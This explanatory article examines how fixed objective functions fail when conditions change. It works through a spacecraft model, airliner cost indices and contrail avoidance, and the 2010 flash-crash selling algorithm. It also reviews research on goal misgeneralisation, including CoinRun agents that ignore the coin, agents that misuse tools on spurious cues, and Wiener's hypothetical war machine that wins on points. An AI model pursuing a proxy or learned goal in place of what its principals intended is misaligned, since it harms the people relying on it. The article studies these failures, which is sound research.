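# Fixed objective functions in autonomous systems and how they fail when conditions change

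## What an objective function is and what it means to fix one in advance

An objective function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or plan. An autonomous system that plans predicts the result of each option, scores the results with this rule, and takes the option with the best score. Examples include the computer that picks an airliner's speed and the software that steers a self-driving car. Designers may write the rule as a cost to minimize or as a reward or utility to maximize, and they can convert one into the other by changing its sign.

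People usually write the objective function before the system starts operating. They choose the quantities that count, such as fuel burned or minutes late, and the weights, which are the numbers that set how much of one quantity the system will give up for another. If the system cannot revise those choices itself, its objective is fixed, or hard-coded. Engineers can read a fixed objective, test the plans it produces and predict with some confidence what the system will do. But its designers had a certain range of situations in mind, called the design conditions. Outside that range, the system still ranks its options in the same way and produces a best-scoring plan, without warning that the conditions are different.

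The objective function can also differ from the intended objective, which is what designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. Sensors can seldom measure the intended objective directly, so the objective function contains proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for it. For example, a count of hard-braking events might stand in for a comfortable ride. A proxy that tracks the intended objective closely under the design conditions may track it only loosely under others.

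### A spacecraft and the price of time

A spacecraft at rest must cover a distance d and stop. It fires its engine to reach a speed v, coasts, and fires again to brake. Each burn uses fuel in proportion to the change in speed, so in suitable units the trip uses 2v of fuel. If the burns are short, the trip lasts d/v seconds.

Suppose the designers score plans by fuel alone, where lower is better. A trip at speed 1 scores 2, a trip at speed 0.1 scores 0.2, and a trip at speed 0.01 scores 0.02. A slower plan always scores better. A speed of zero would use no fuel, but the craft would never arrive, so no best plan exists. Software minimising this function would return the slowest speed its number format or search range allowed, so the programmer's choice of those limits would determine how long the voyage took.

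One repair is a constraint, a limit that a plan must respect whatever its score. If the craft must arrive within 100 seconds, the cheapest speed is d/100. The other repair is a price k on each second, which gives the cost

J(v) = 2v + kd/v.

Going faster raises the fuel term and lowers the time term. The cost is lowest where the slope of the curve, 2 − kd/v², is zero, which happens at v = √(kd/2). With d = 100 and k = 0.02, the best speed is 1, the trip takes 100 seconds, and the cost is 4, with 2 for fuel and 2 for time. Airlines enter a number much like k, called the cost index, into the flight computer.

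On this trip, the deadline and the time penalty produce the same plan. If the distance doubles, the craft with the 100-second deadline flies at speed 2, while the craft with the time penalty flies at about 1.41 and takes 141 seconds. Someone who had only watched trips of length 100 could not tell which rule the craft was using.

Now suppose time becomes four times as valuable while the flight software keeps its old k. The craft still flies at speed 1. Under the new weight, that trip's total is 2 + 8 = 10, whereas a trip at speed 2 would total 4 + 4 = 8. The old plan's total is 25% higher, a mild loss for a weight that is wrong by a factor of four. In general, if the true weight on time is m times the one in the software, the old plan's total is (1 + m)/(2√m) times the lowest possible total. That is 6% higher when m is 2 and about five times as high when m is 100. The total changes little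 near its minimum, so moderate errors in a weight do little harm here, which is probably one reason fixed weights can serve for years without complaint.

In the second change, the battery dies after 60 seconds, and the objective has no term for the battery. The craft sets off at speed 1, loses power 60 units along, cannot brake, and drifts through its target. The right value of k has not changed, and the plan still scores 4, the lowest score available, yet it fails completely. A speed of 5/3 would have brought the craft in at the 60-second mark with a score of 4.53, which is 13% higher. A craft with k set at 0.08 makes the trip in 50 seconds and survives. Over a distance of 200, though, it needs 71 seconds, so its designers would be wrong to conclude from the shorter trip that their objective copes with weak batteries.

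### Decisions in sequence

The spacecraft picks one number once, but most autonomous systems choose repeatedly, and each choice changes the situation in which they make the next. The standard mathematical description of this is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the system can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action in each state.

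Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise, the return, as the sum

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. In reinforcement learning a program finds a good policy by trial and error, and the reward function is its objective function.

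The spacecraft fits this form. Its state is its position, speed and remaining fuel. Its action each second is how hard to burn, and its reward each second is −k minus the fuel burned. With γ equal to 1, the return for a whole trip is −(2v + kd/v), the negative of the earlier cost. Neither the state nor the reward includes the battery's charge. A policy can respond only to what the state contains, so even if the reward heavily penalized losing power, the craft could not time its burns according to that charge.

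### What can change

Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the situations a system was designed or trained for and those it meets in use. Several different things can shift, and for a fixed objective it matters which:

- The environment can change. The battery is weaker, or the target lies at 200 instead of 100.
- The relative value of the terms can change, as when a second comes to be worth 0.08.
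- The options can change. A stuck valve keeps the speed below 0.8, or a tug turns up and offers a tow. A tow burns none of the craft's own fuel, so a formula that counts only fuel and time ranks a quick tow first, whatever the tug's owner charges.
- What people want can change. The owners put a passenger on board and begin to care about jolts, for which the formula has no term.
- The system's own description of the world can change. New software tracks two propellants where the old software tracked "fuel", and somebody has to decide what the 2v now refers to.

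Wibowo and colleagues instead start from a single step of interaction and find five parts that can shift: the starting state, how the system observes the state, how its chosen action is carried out, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. This is more detailed than a single category for "the environment" and useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a sensor or a thruster is at fault. But it has no separate category for what people want, so if they change their minds and nobody rewrites the reward, none of the five parts changes.

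Their practical finding applies to any such list. In the benchmark results they collected and in their own experiments with three learning algorithms in small grid worlds, the ranking of methods depended on which part shifted, and no method performed best under every change. Calling a system robust to distribution shift without specifying which shift therefore means very little.

### Wiener's worry and Russell's criticism

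The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early account of the problem in his 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He began with machines that play games. The simplest kind scores each legal move by adding up numerical weights for pieces gained or lost, mobility and command of the board, then plays the move with the highest total. The draughts (checkers) programs of the day also reviewed records of past games and adjusted the weights to suit the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

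These programs were still clumsy in the endgame, which Wiener attributed to their use of the same strategy at every stage of play. The evaluation suited a crowded board but lost much of its relevance once few pieces remained and the players had to get into position. This is an example from real machines of a fixed objective remaining in use after the conditions it was designed for had changed, even within a single game. It also shows that learning the weights from experience does not by itself solve the problem, since the programs had learned their weights and then applied them throughout the game.

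Wiener's better-known examples are hypothetical. The makers of a machine for nuclear war would have to train it on a war game, because they have no record of nuclear wars to use. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points with a policy that sacrifices national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner's problem is partly one of timing, and Wiener emphasized that people can correct a machine only if their understanding of it keeps pace with its operation. The factory alone is a weak example, because the owner has six months to notice the bottles. The argument is much stronger when a machine finishes its task faster than anyone can read its output.

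Nearly sixty years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned the worry into a criticism of how the field builds its machines. He made it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In what he calls the "standard model" of AI, a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes him calling the model "a mistake" because such machines benefit us only if we specify our objectives completely and correctly. More intelligence does not help, because a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve whatever objective we specified.

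Russell's alternative, from his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is a machine that must pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain about what they are. If the objectives could be specified completely and correctly, no uncertainty would remain, and the result would be the standard model as a special case. Two lines of research build on Russell's idea. In inverse reward design, a machine treats the reward it receives from its designer as evidence of what the designer wanted. In assistance games, a machine and a person act together, and only the person knows the goal.

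Few researchers would defend the assumption Russell criticizes, that people can write down everything they want. Researchers still rely on it because their tools require it: a route planner takes a cost function as input, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm takes a reward function. The assumption seems acceptable for the spacecraft if an operator knows the state of the battery and how valuable time is, and can reset k before each trip. Russell's criticism is strongest where nobody could list the conditions that matter, or where nobody is there to reset the objective.

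### Three faults that look alike from outside

A wrong objective is only one possible reason an autonomous system does something its owners did not want. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) distinguished two others in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Sometimes the designer has the right objective but lacks the resources to consult it often. Sometimes the formal objective is correct and the system would behave well with perfect beliefs, but it decides badly because its data were poor or its model too crude. A wrong objective, they wrote, leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

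In the spacecraft example, if k is 0.02 but should be 0.08, better sensors and a faster computer won't correct it. But if k is right and the computer's estimate of the distance to the target is 100 units when the actual distance is 150, the craft brakes 50 units short, and a correct measurement fixes the problem.

The dead battery is harder to classify because the same missing fact can cause a fault in the computer's model of the world or reveal one in its objective, depending on whether the battery affects something the objective counts. The task was to arrive and stop. If the model had included the battery, the computer would have rejected the slow plan under the same cost function, so the fault is in the model. But suppose the battery only powers a heater for live animals on board. The craft then arrives, stops and scores 4 as predicted, but the animals die. In this case the objective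 is wrong because it doesn't count the animals' survival, and including the battery in the model would not have helped.

Another fault can arise only in systems that learn. Suppose the designers get the reward exactly right and train the spacecraft by trial and error, but every training trip is to a station with a bright beacon beside it. Flying to the station and flying to the beacon earn the same reward on these trips, so which one the spacecraft learns depends on which the learning algorithm picks up more easily. If it learns to fly to the beacon, it will go to the wrong place when the beacon is somewhere else. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its reward was for.

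A useful test of a failure is to score what happened with the objective as written. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a system with a misspecified reward scores well on that reward while doing what nobody intended, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on it. A system with a wrong model of the world can also score badly, but it improves once it has the facts, while in goal misgeneralisation the system may have been able to observe the relevant fact all along.

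### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation is an early experiment with small neural networks and an arcade game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to study how well agents handle levels they did not see in training. A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin gives a reward.

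Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable spot. The agents ran and jumped as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards in training, much as the spacecraft's deadline and its time penalty had led to identical plans at a distance of 100. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents went for the coin far more often.

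The experimenters interpreted the agents' goal as "go right", but "go to the end wall" would have explained the same behaviour. They therefore examined each agent's two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there. The experimenters then built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. The critic rated positions just before the wall highest, but the actor continued through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor and critic had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward signal.

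The word "goal" is open to dispute. Langosco and colleagues give a formal criterion: test reward is low, and modeling the agent as a reward-seeker explains its path better than modeling it as a fixed mechanism. In a small grid world, the criterion worked as intended, giving a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never define how low "low reward" must be. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but not that it have any internal representation of a goal.

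That last point matters for CoinRun, because later work suggests that its agents hardly register the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure of its next move. It mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and handing over at random moments worked better. They also trained helper policies to decide when to call the expert. A helper given the raw screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was in view and never when it was not. A helper given only the agent's internal state called the expert less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), apparently because it was responding to ledges. These results are in slight tension with the original experiment, where even agents trained without any randomly placed coins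 missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that cannot see coins.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) reported a similar small surplus in *CoinRun*. Their standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a crude policy that always moved right, and they attributed the difference to the agent avoiding monsters and lava. They were testing a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI, which uses unrewarded footage from the new levels to form two hypotheses about what the reward was for, then shows a person a picture of each. With that person's one answer, the agent reached 71.70%. A version that tried to satisfy both hypotheses without asking anyone reached 65.42%, so a simple form of Russell's uncertainty about objectives did help. The paper's claim to have solved the problem is overstated, because the agent still missed more than a quarter of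 the coins.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a short argument for why a few unusual levels make such a difference. Let α be the share of training levels in which the true goal and the proxy call for different behaviour, and scale the return so that it runs from 0 to 1 on each level. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere can lose at most α in average return. If training stops within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, such a policy may pass as good enough. In the paper's maze experiments, ordinary training went wrong until these levels made up about 10% of the total in two environments and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun does not apply generally.

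Their remedy is to train against an adversary that seeks out high-regret levels, where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best achievable. In most tests, this protected agents at values of α where ordinary training failed. It failed when revealing levels were even rarer, and in one environment a version that had to estimate regret from samples did worse than ordinary training. The method also assumes that the designers' reward is correct in the rare situations they have thought about least.

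More recent work has moved from showing the effect to predicting it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to fetch objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, most of them in two stages with a different target in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen. A single score per object was enough to predict, for about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would pick more often. This regularity is better evidence than CoinRun for describing agents as having goals. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, and preferences learned in the first stage persisted after the second, even when the second target was unrelated.

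The same pattern appears in agents that use software tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent trained on factual questions, which came with a particular pair of text tags and typically required a web search, and on mathematical questions, which required a Python interpreter. When the experimenters added the tags to a mathematical question, the agent ran a web search.

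## Fuel against time in an airliner's flight computer

In a modern airliner, a computer called the flight management system calculates how fast to climb, cruise and descend. Its objective function has the same two terms as the spacecraft's, fuel and time, and a single number called the cost index sets their relative weight. The airline chooses the number, the crew enters it before departure, and the computer uses it as entered.

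### From the cost of a trip to one number

Airbus' *getting to grips with the cost index* (1998), a brochure for airlines, starts from the cost of a whole trip:

C = pF + qT + C₀.

Here F is the fuel burned in kilograms, T is the flight time in minutes, p is the price of a kilogram of fuel, q is the cost of a minute in the air, and C₀ is the total fixed cost. The cost of a minute includes crew time, maintenance scheduled by flying hours, and sometimes part of the cost of owning or leasing the aircraft. It excludes maintenance scheduled by number of flights, because a faster flight does not reduce it.

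The fixed costs are the same for every plan, so they cannot affect which plan is cheapest. Dividing the other two terms by p changes every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. What remains is

F + CI × T, where CI = q/p.

The cost index (CI), measured in kilograms per minute, is the most fuel the computer will burn to arrive one minute sooner. It should equal the cost of a minute divided by the price of a kilogram of fuel, so if a minute costs $15 and fuel costs $0.25 a kilogram, the index should be 60. If the price of fuel doubles, the index should fall to 30. If the cost of a minute then doubles too, the index should return to 60.

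In the cruise, the computer applies the same rule to each nautical mile, looking for the speed that minimises 1/SR + CI/V, where SR is the distance flown per kilogram of fuel and V is ground speed. SR depends on weight, altitude and speed, so the best speed changes during the flight even though CI stays fixed.

### What the index does in flight

At an index of 0, the computer gives time no weight and picks the speed that burns the least fuel per mile. Unlike the spacecraft, an airliner has such a speed, because its wings create extra drag when it flies too slowly. At the highest index, the computer gives fuel little weight and the aircraft flies as fast as the computer allows, which on the A320 family is Mach 0.80, or 80% of the speed of sound.

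Between these extremes, a higher index makes the aircraft climb at a higher speed but a shallower angle, cruise faster, and descend later and more steeply. In Airbus's figures for an A320, the climb speed rises from 308 knots at an index of 0 to 340 knots at 100, and the descent speed from 252 knots at 0 to 342 knots at 80.

The computer adjusts the aircraft's speed for wind without any change in the index. A 50-knot headwind raises the best cruising speed by about 0.005 Mach, because flying faster shortens the time spent in the headwind. A fixed objective is therefore more adaptable than a fixed speed. Airbus calculated that an A340 flying 6,000 nautical miles at a constant Mach number would burn 500 kg more fuel than one following the index, for the same flight time.

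The table below uses Airbus's rounded figures for the A320 family over 2,000 nautical miles. Its first columns compare each index with an index of 0, and the last two convert the differences into money at $15 a minute.

| Cost index (kg/min) | Minutes saved | Extra fuel (kg) | Net saving, fuel at $0.25/kg | Net saving, fuel at $0.50/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 50 | $63 | $50 |
| 40 | 8 | 200 | $70 | $20 |
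| 60 | 11 | 350 | $78 | −$10 |
| 80 | 13 | 500 | $70 | −$55 |
| 100 | 13 | 650 | $33 | −$130 |

At the lower fuel price, the saving is greatest at 60, as the formula predicts. At the higher price, the best of the listed values is 20, close to the correct value of 30.

### What an outdated index costs

If fuel doubles in price and the airline leaves the index at 60, each flight costs about $60 more than it would with an index of 20, according to the table. Fuel and time for a flight of this length cost roughly $10,000 at the new price, so the loss is about 0.6%.

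Airbus's figures for the cost of such errors are of the same order, though higher for some aircraft. An error of $5 a minute in the cost of time, which shifts the index by 20 when fuel costs $0.25 a kilogram, raises the cost of a trip by between 0.2% and almost 2%. Failing to notice a change of $0.25 a gallon in the fuel price raises it by up to 1%. The brochure says such losses may be negligible on one flight but are meaningful over a year across a fleet.

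As with the spacecraft, the total cost changes little near its minimum, because at the correct index the fuel needed to save one more minute costs as much as that minute is worth. Close to the best speed, doubling the error in speed roughly quadruples the loss. The index also has a limited effect on the flight. Between an index of 0 and one of 100, the flight time in the table changes by 13 minutes out of nearly five hours, and the aircraft burns most of its fuel whatever the index.

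The money amounts in these 1998 figures are badly out of date. The highest fuel-price bracket in Airbus's tables of suggested values begins at $0.90 a gallon. US airlines paid $4.11 a gallon in April 2026, up from $2.31 a year earlier, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soaring jet fuel costs slam airlines, sending airfares higher and profits lower* (2026). If the cost of a minute stayed the same over that year, the correct index fell by 44%, for example from 40 to about 22.

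### How airlines set the index

Airbus recommended a separate estimate for each route and a review every month. Of the twelve unnamed airlines whose practices it listed, only three had calculated an index. Three others picked a value that gave a speed at or near long-range cruise, a standard speed that trades 1% of the aircraft's maximum range for faster flight. Two set the index to keep to the timetable, two changed it with fuel prices and ignored the cost of time, one adapted it only to speed requirements, and one took its values from other aircraft models or manufacturers.

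Most of these airlines were therefore not using the index to minimise cost. If an airline picks a speed first and then looks up the index that produces it, the index does not show how much the airline values a minute. Airbus objected that the index is for optimising trips, not controlling speed, but explained that airlines found this hard because flight departments struggled to persuade their own financial analysts to estimate the cost of an extra minute. For many airlines, then, the main problem was probably that the index had never been right, rather than that it had gone out of date. The software company OpenAirlines still says the index is often misunderstood or wrongly implemented.

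By the third week of the 2026 war in Iran, jet fuel had doubled in price in Europe, according to The Korea Herald's *Global airlines hike fares, cut routes as fuel costs balloon*. Even an airline that reviewed its index every month could have missed most of the rise. US airlines had largely stopped hedging (fixing fuel prices in advance), so the increase affected them immediately. The responses airlines announced were commercial. They raised fares and cancelled flights, and by September American, United and Southwest were cutting their least profitable routes, according to Osmonbekov's (2026) *American, United and Southwest are all cutting 'marginal routes'*.

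Neither the Los Angeles Times nor The Korea Herald lists slower flying among the airlines' responses. This is weak evidence that airlines did not slow down, since an airline can lower its cost index without announcing it. US airlines used about 0.1% less fuel in April 2026 than a year earlier, but this doesn't show whether they flew slower, because the total also depends on how many flights they operated.

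### A cost with no term in the formula

Contrails are the white lines of ice cloud that form behind aircraft in cold, humid air. Many vanish quickly, but some spread into thin cloud that lasts for hours and traps heat. Contrails.org, a research organisation that works on avoiding contrails, estimates that they cause 1% to 2% of global warming (*The UK and Google are testing changes to flight paths*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). A small minority of flights causes most of this warming, because the humid air they form in is patchy.

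The trip-cost formula has no term for contrails, so the computer will choose a plan that does more damage to the climate if it is slightly cheaper. Suppose the most economical altitude lies in a humid layer for a quarter of a flight that burns 45 tonnes of fuel. By Airbus's figures for the A340, flying 2,000 feet lower burns about 1.5% more fuel, or 170 kg over that quarter, which releases about half a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the contrail would warm the climate as much as 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the lower altitude is much better for the climate, but the computer rejects it because the extra fuel raises the trip cost.

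No value of the cost index can correct this, since the index only trades fuel against time. A carbon tax on fuel could make it slightly worse, because the extra 170 kg of fuel would be more expensive, making the computer more likely to stay in the humid layer.

The direct repair is to add a third term for the warming caused by contrails. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which American Airlines' flight-planning software added a notional $50 to the cost of each plan for every tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent in its forecast contrails. Avoiding a contrail that would cause as much warming as 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide was therefore worth $500. That would buy about 660 kg of fuel at the US price of April 2025, but only about 370 kg at the price of April 2026. A fixed contrail price can therefore go out of date, as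 the cost index can, and the software will avoid fewer contrails when fuel becomes more expensive.

### What the trials found

The American Airlines trial ran from January to May 2025 on flights from the United States to Europe, most of them at night, when contrails warm the climate. Every two or three weeks, the organisers randomly assigned each pair of cities to a treatment group or a control group. They counted only flights whose ordinary plan was forecast to cause contrail warming equal to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For flights in the treatment group, the software also produced a plan that included the contrail term. The dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, could use or ignore it. Software then matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

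The 1,232 flights in the treatment group left visible contrails along 5.3% of the distance they flew, compared with 5.9% for the 1,172 control flights. The reduction was 11.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 20%. Dispatchers released the contrail-avoiding plan for only 190 flights, and only 112 of those flew it as planned, leaving 62% less contrail than the control group.

Press coverage led with the 62% figure, and PYMNTS's *Google and American Airlines Use AI to Reduce Contrails 62%* applied it to all 2,400 flights. The 11.6% is better evidence of what the system achieved, because only that comparison is fully randomised. The 112 flights may have differed from the rest in ways that affect contrails. For example, dispatchers used the new plans less often when they were busy, which may happen more in bad weather. To check, Sankar and colleagues compared the 112 flights with ordinary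 plans the software had drawn up for the same journeys. The forecast reduction was 49%, which suggests most of the effect is real.

The trial found no clear fuel penalty. After adjusting for aircraft type, the 112 flights burned 0.02% more fuel than the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.2% less to 1.2% more. An earlier test of about 70 flights cut contrails by 54% but used about 2% more fuel, as AVweb reported in *Contrail Avoidance Possible But Uses More Fuel*. Google estimates that avoiding contrails across American's whole fleet would raise fuel use by 0.3%, a figure PYMNTS also gives.

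When the French airline Amelia tested a contrail-avoidance system from Thales, it used a constraint instead of a price, rejecting any change of plan that would add more than 3% to a flight's fuel. FlightGlobal's *Thales eyes expansion of contrail-avoidance trials after Amelia test success* reports that only 59 of more than 6,400 flights in 2025 needed a change, and that the climate impact of those flights fell by an average of 70% for 0.1% more fuel. No change added more than about 1%, so the limit was never reached. These figures come from a scientific start-up's analysis and spot checks with ground cameras, without a randomised control group. Cathay Pacific and Google have since reported a cut of roughly 40% in contrail warming in early tests, according to Galen (2026), in *Cathay Pacific and Google Test AI Contrail Avoidance*, published on a press-release distribution site.

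### Whether the trade is worth making

The extra fuel burned to avoid contrails certainly adds carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for centuries. A contrail lasts for hours, or a day or so at most, and the warming avoided is an estimate. Critics mainly doubt whether anyone can estimate that warming well enough to justify the fuel.

*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) estimated that warming fell by 69% on 112 flights, using average values for the season, latitude and time of day. In the journal's open review, one anonymous referee accepted the reduction in contrails but called the warming results "more or less random", because the weather on the day largely determines how much warming a contrail causes. Another pointed out that visible contrail length is only a proxy for climate impact, since contrails differ in thickness and in how long they last.

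The trial team replied in July 2026 that it had counted warming only where the satellite images showed a contrail, so its calculation already accounted for the weather. It also added a second estimate of the reduction, 83%, based on weather forecasts for each observed contrail. The reply answers part of the criticism. Both estimates are well above zero, but the gap between them shows how much the result depends on the method. Both also take their warming values from the same contrail model.

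Sankar and colleagues converted contrail warming into tonnes of carbon dioxide by comparing the two over 100 years. Over 20 years, the same contrail would count for several times as many tonnes, because less of the carbon dioxide's effect would fall within the period. Someone who cares mostly about warming in the next two decades should accept a larger fuel penalty to avoid it than someone who cares about the next two centuries, even if they agree on the physics.

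For a flight that burns 45 tonnes of fuel, the worst fuel penalty within the trial's confidence interval, 1.2%, adds about 1.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If avoidance removes half of a contrail forecast to warm the climate as much as 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the benefit is equivalent to 5 tonnes. By this rough calculation, the flight does harm only if the forecast overstates the warming by a factor of about three or more. An error that large is possible for a single flight but seems less likely as an average over many night flights. The case for avoidance is weaker by day, when contrails also reflect sunlight and can have no net effect or even cool the climate, so avoiding them could burn extra fuel and also remove a cooling effect.

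### Why the index mostly works

Airlines have used the cost index for decades, often with poorly chosen values, and have usually paid slightly too much as a result. One reason the excess is small is that errors in the index have gradual effects, as the table showed. But if a flight arrives ten minutes late and forty passengers miss their connections, the tenth minute may cost far more than the first nine, which a constant price per minute cannot represent.

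Crews deal with such cases by changing the cost index, whereas the spacecraft with the failing battery had nobody on board to make such a change. Airbus advises crews who leave late to consider a higher index, after checking how much extra fuel they would use to save the time. If fuel runs lower than planned, it advises them to try a lower index on a spare copy of the flight plan and check the predicted fuel before entering the new value in the live plan.

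Safety limits are also separate from the objective. The computer keeps the cruising speed at least 0.02 Mach below the aircraft's certified maximum, however high the index is. A crew that sets the index to zero must still carry the required fuel reserves. Someone who types 600 instead of 60 will therefore waste fuel, but the computer will not exceed the speed limit.

Relying on people to reset the objective works less well for contrails. Airlines notice a wrong fuel price when they pay for fuel, and they hear from passengers who miss connections, but the warming from a contrail costs them nothing. Ritchie notes in *Technology can cut plane contrails by two-thirds* that dispatchers in the American Airlines trial had no obligation or incentive to choose the new plans. They told the trial team that they disliked mid-flight climbs and descents, worried about turbulence, and lacked the usual software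 features for joining the fixed tracks across the Atlantic. American has not made contrail avoidance routine in its planning, according to Newser's *American Airlines Now Using AI to Keep Climate Honest*.

A British trial called Operation Blue Skies will move the decision from dispatchers to air traffic controllers. On 20 to 40 days in each of the next two winters, controllers in the eastern half of the North Atlantic corridor will tell some flights to change altitude by up to 2,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times reports that about 10,000 flights will cross the area during the tests and that 1% to 5% of them will change altitude. The trial should also help show whether controllers can move several aircraft out of a humid region at once. Each airline's software plans its own flights, and Julien Lopez of Thales warned in FlightGlobal that if every European airline suddenly began avoiding contrails,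 large numbers of aircraft would need the same airspace.

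## The sell order that tracked trading volume on 6 May 2010

A trading algorithm's own orders become part of the market it measures, whereas an airliner's flight computer can treat the price of fuel as given because the plane's speed doesn't affect it. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an algorithm sold $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace that depended on total trading volume in the market. During the sale, the main US share indices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, in what became known as the flash crash.

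The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by staff at two US regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary, with a minute-by-minute account.

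### The order and its rule

The seller was a mutual fund company, which journalists soon identified as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. It decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell further. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that day. A seller of E-minis gains when the index falls, which offsets losses on shares.

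Selling 75,000 contracts at once would use up the waiting buy orders and push the price down, so large sellers split their orders into small pieces. The fund's algorithm counted the contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute and aimed to sell 9% of that number, "without regard to price or time". Expressed as an objective function, its task each minute was to minimize the gap between its own sales and 0.09V, where V is the previous minute's volume. The fund presumably intended to complete the hedge at a reasonable price without disturbing the market. Volume served as a proxy for liquidity, the market's capacity to absorb sales without a large change in price.

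Trading volume is a sensible proxy on most days, since heavy trading usually means there are many buyers. The 9% setting was not aggressive either. According to *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013), sellers commonly set algorithms of this type to follow 20% of volume.

The fund had carried out a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The fund did have less time that day, because it began at 2:32 p.m., less than two hours before the daily break in E-mini trading. But the sale's speed resulted from trading volume, not from any 20-minute limit in the rule.

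### Volume rose as buyers left

The market was already under stress that day because of the debt crisis in Greece. By 2:30, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The regulators' staffs described what followed in roughly these steps:

1. The algorithm began selling at 2:32. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in very large numbers but rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them. They built up a holding of about 3,300.
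2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, in competition with the algorithm. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.
3. Volume rose, and the algorithm raised its own rate of selling, although the market had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.
4. With few other buyers left, the fast traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the staffs called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
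5. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. The waiting buy orders came to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

*What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), a paper by CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, gives the trading volume for each five-minute period. The last column of the table applies the 9% rule to those figures.

| Eastern time | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of a minute's volume |
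|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 41,038 | 3,693 |

At the rate in the first row, the sale would have taken nearly an hour. By 2:40–2:45, trading volume had more than tripled, so the algorithm's target had too. In the quarter-hour before 2:45:27, the value of waiting buy orders fell by 98%.

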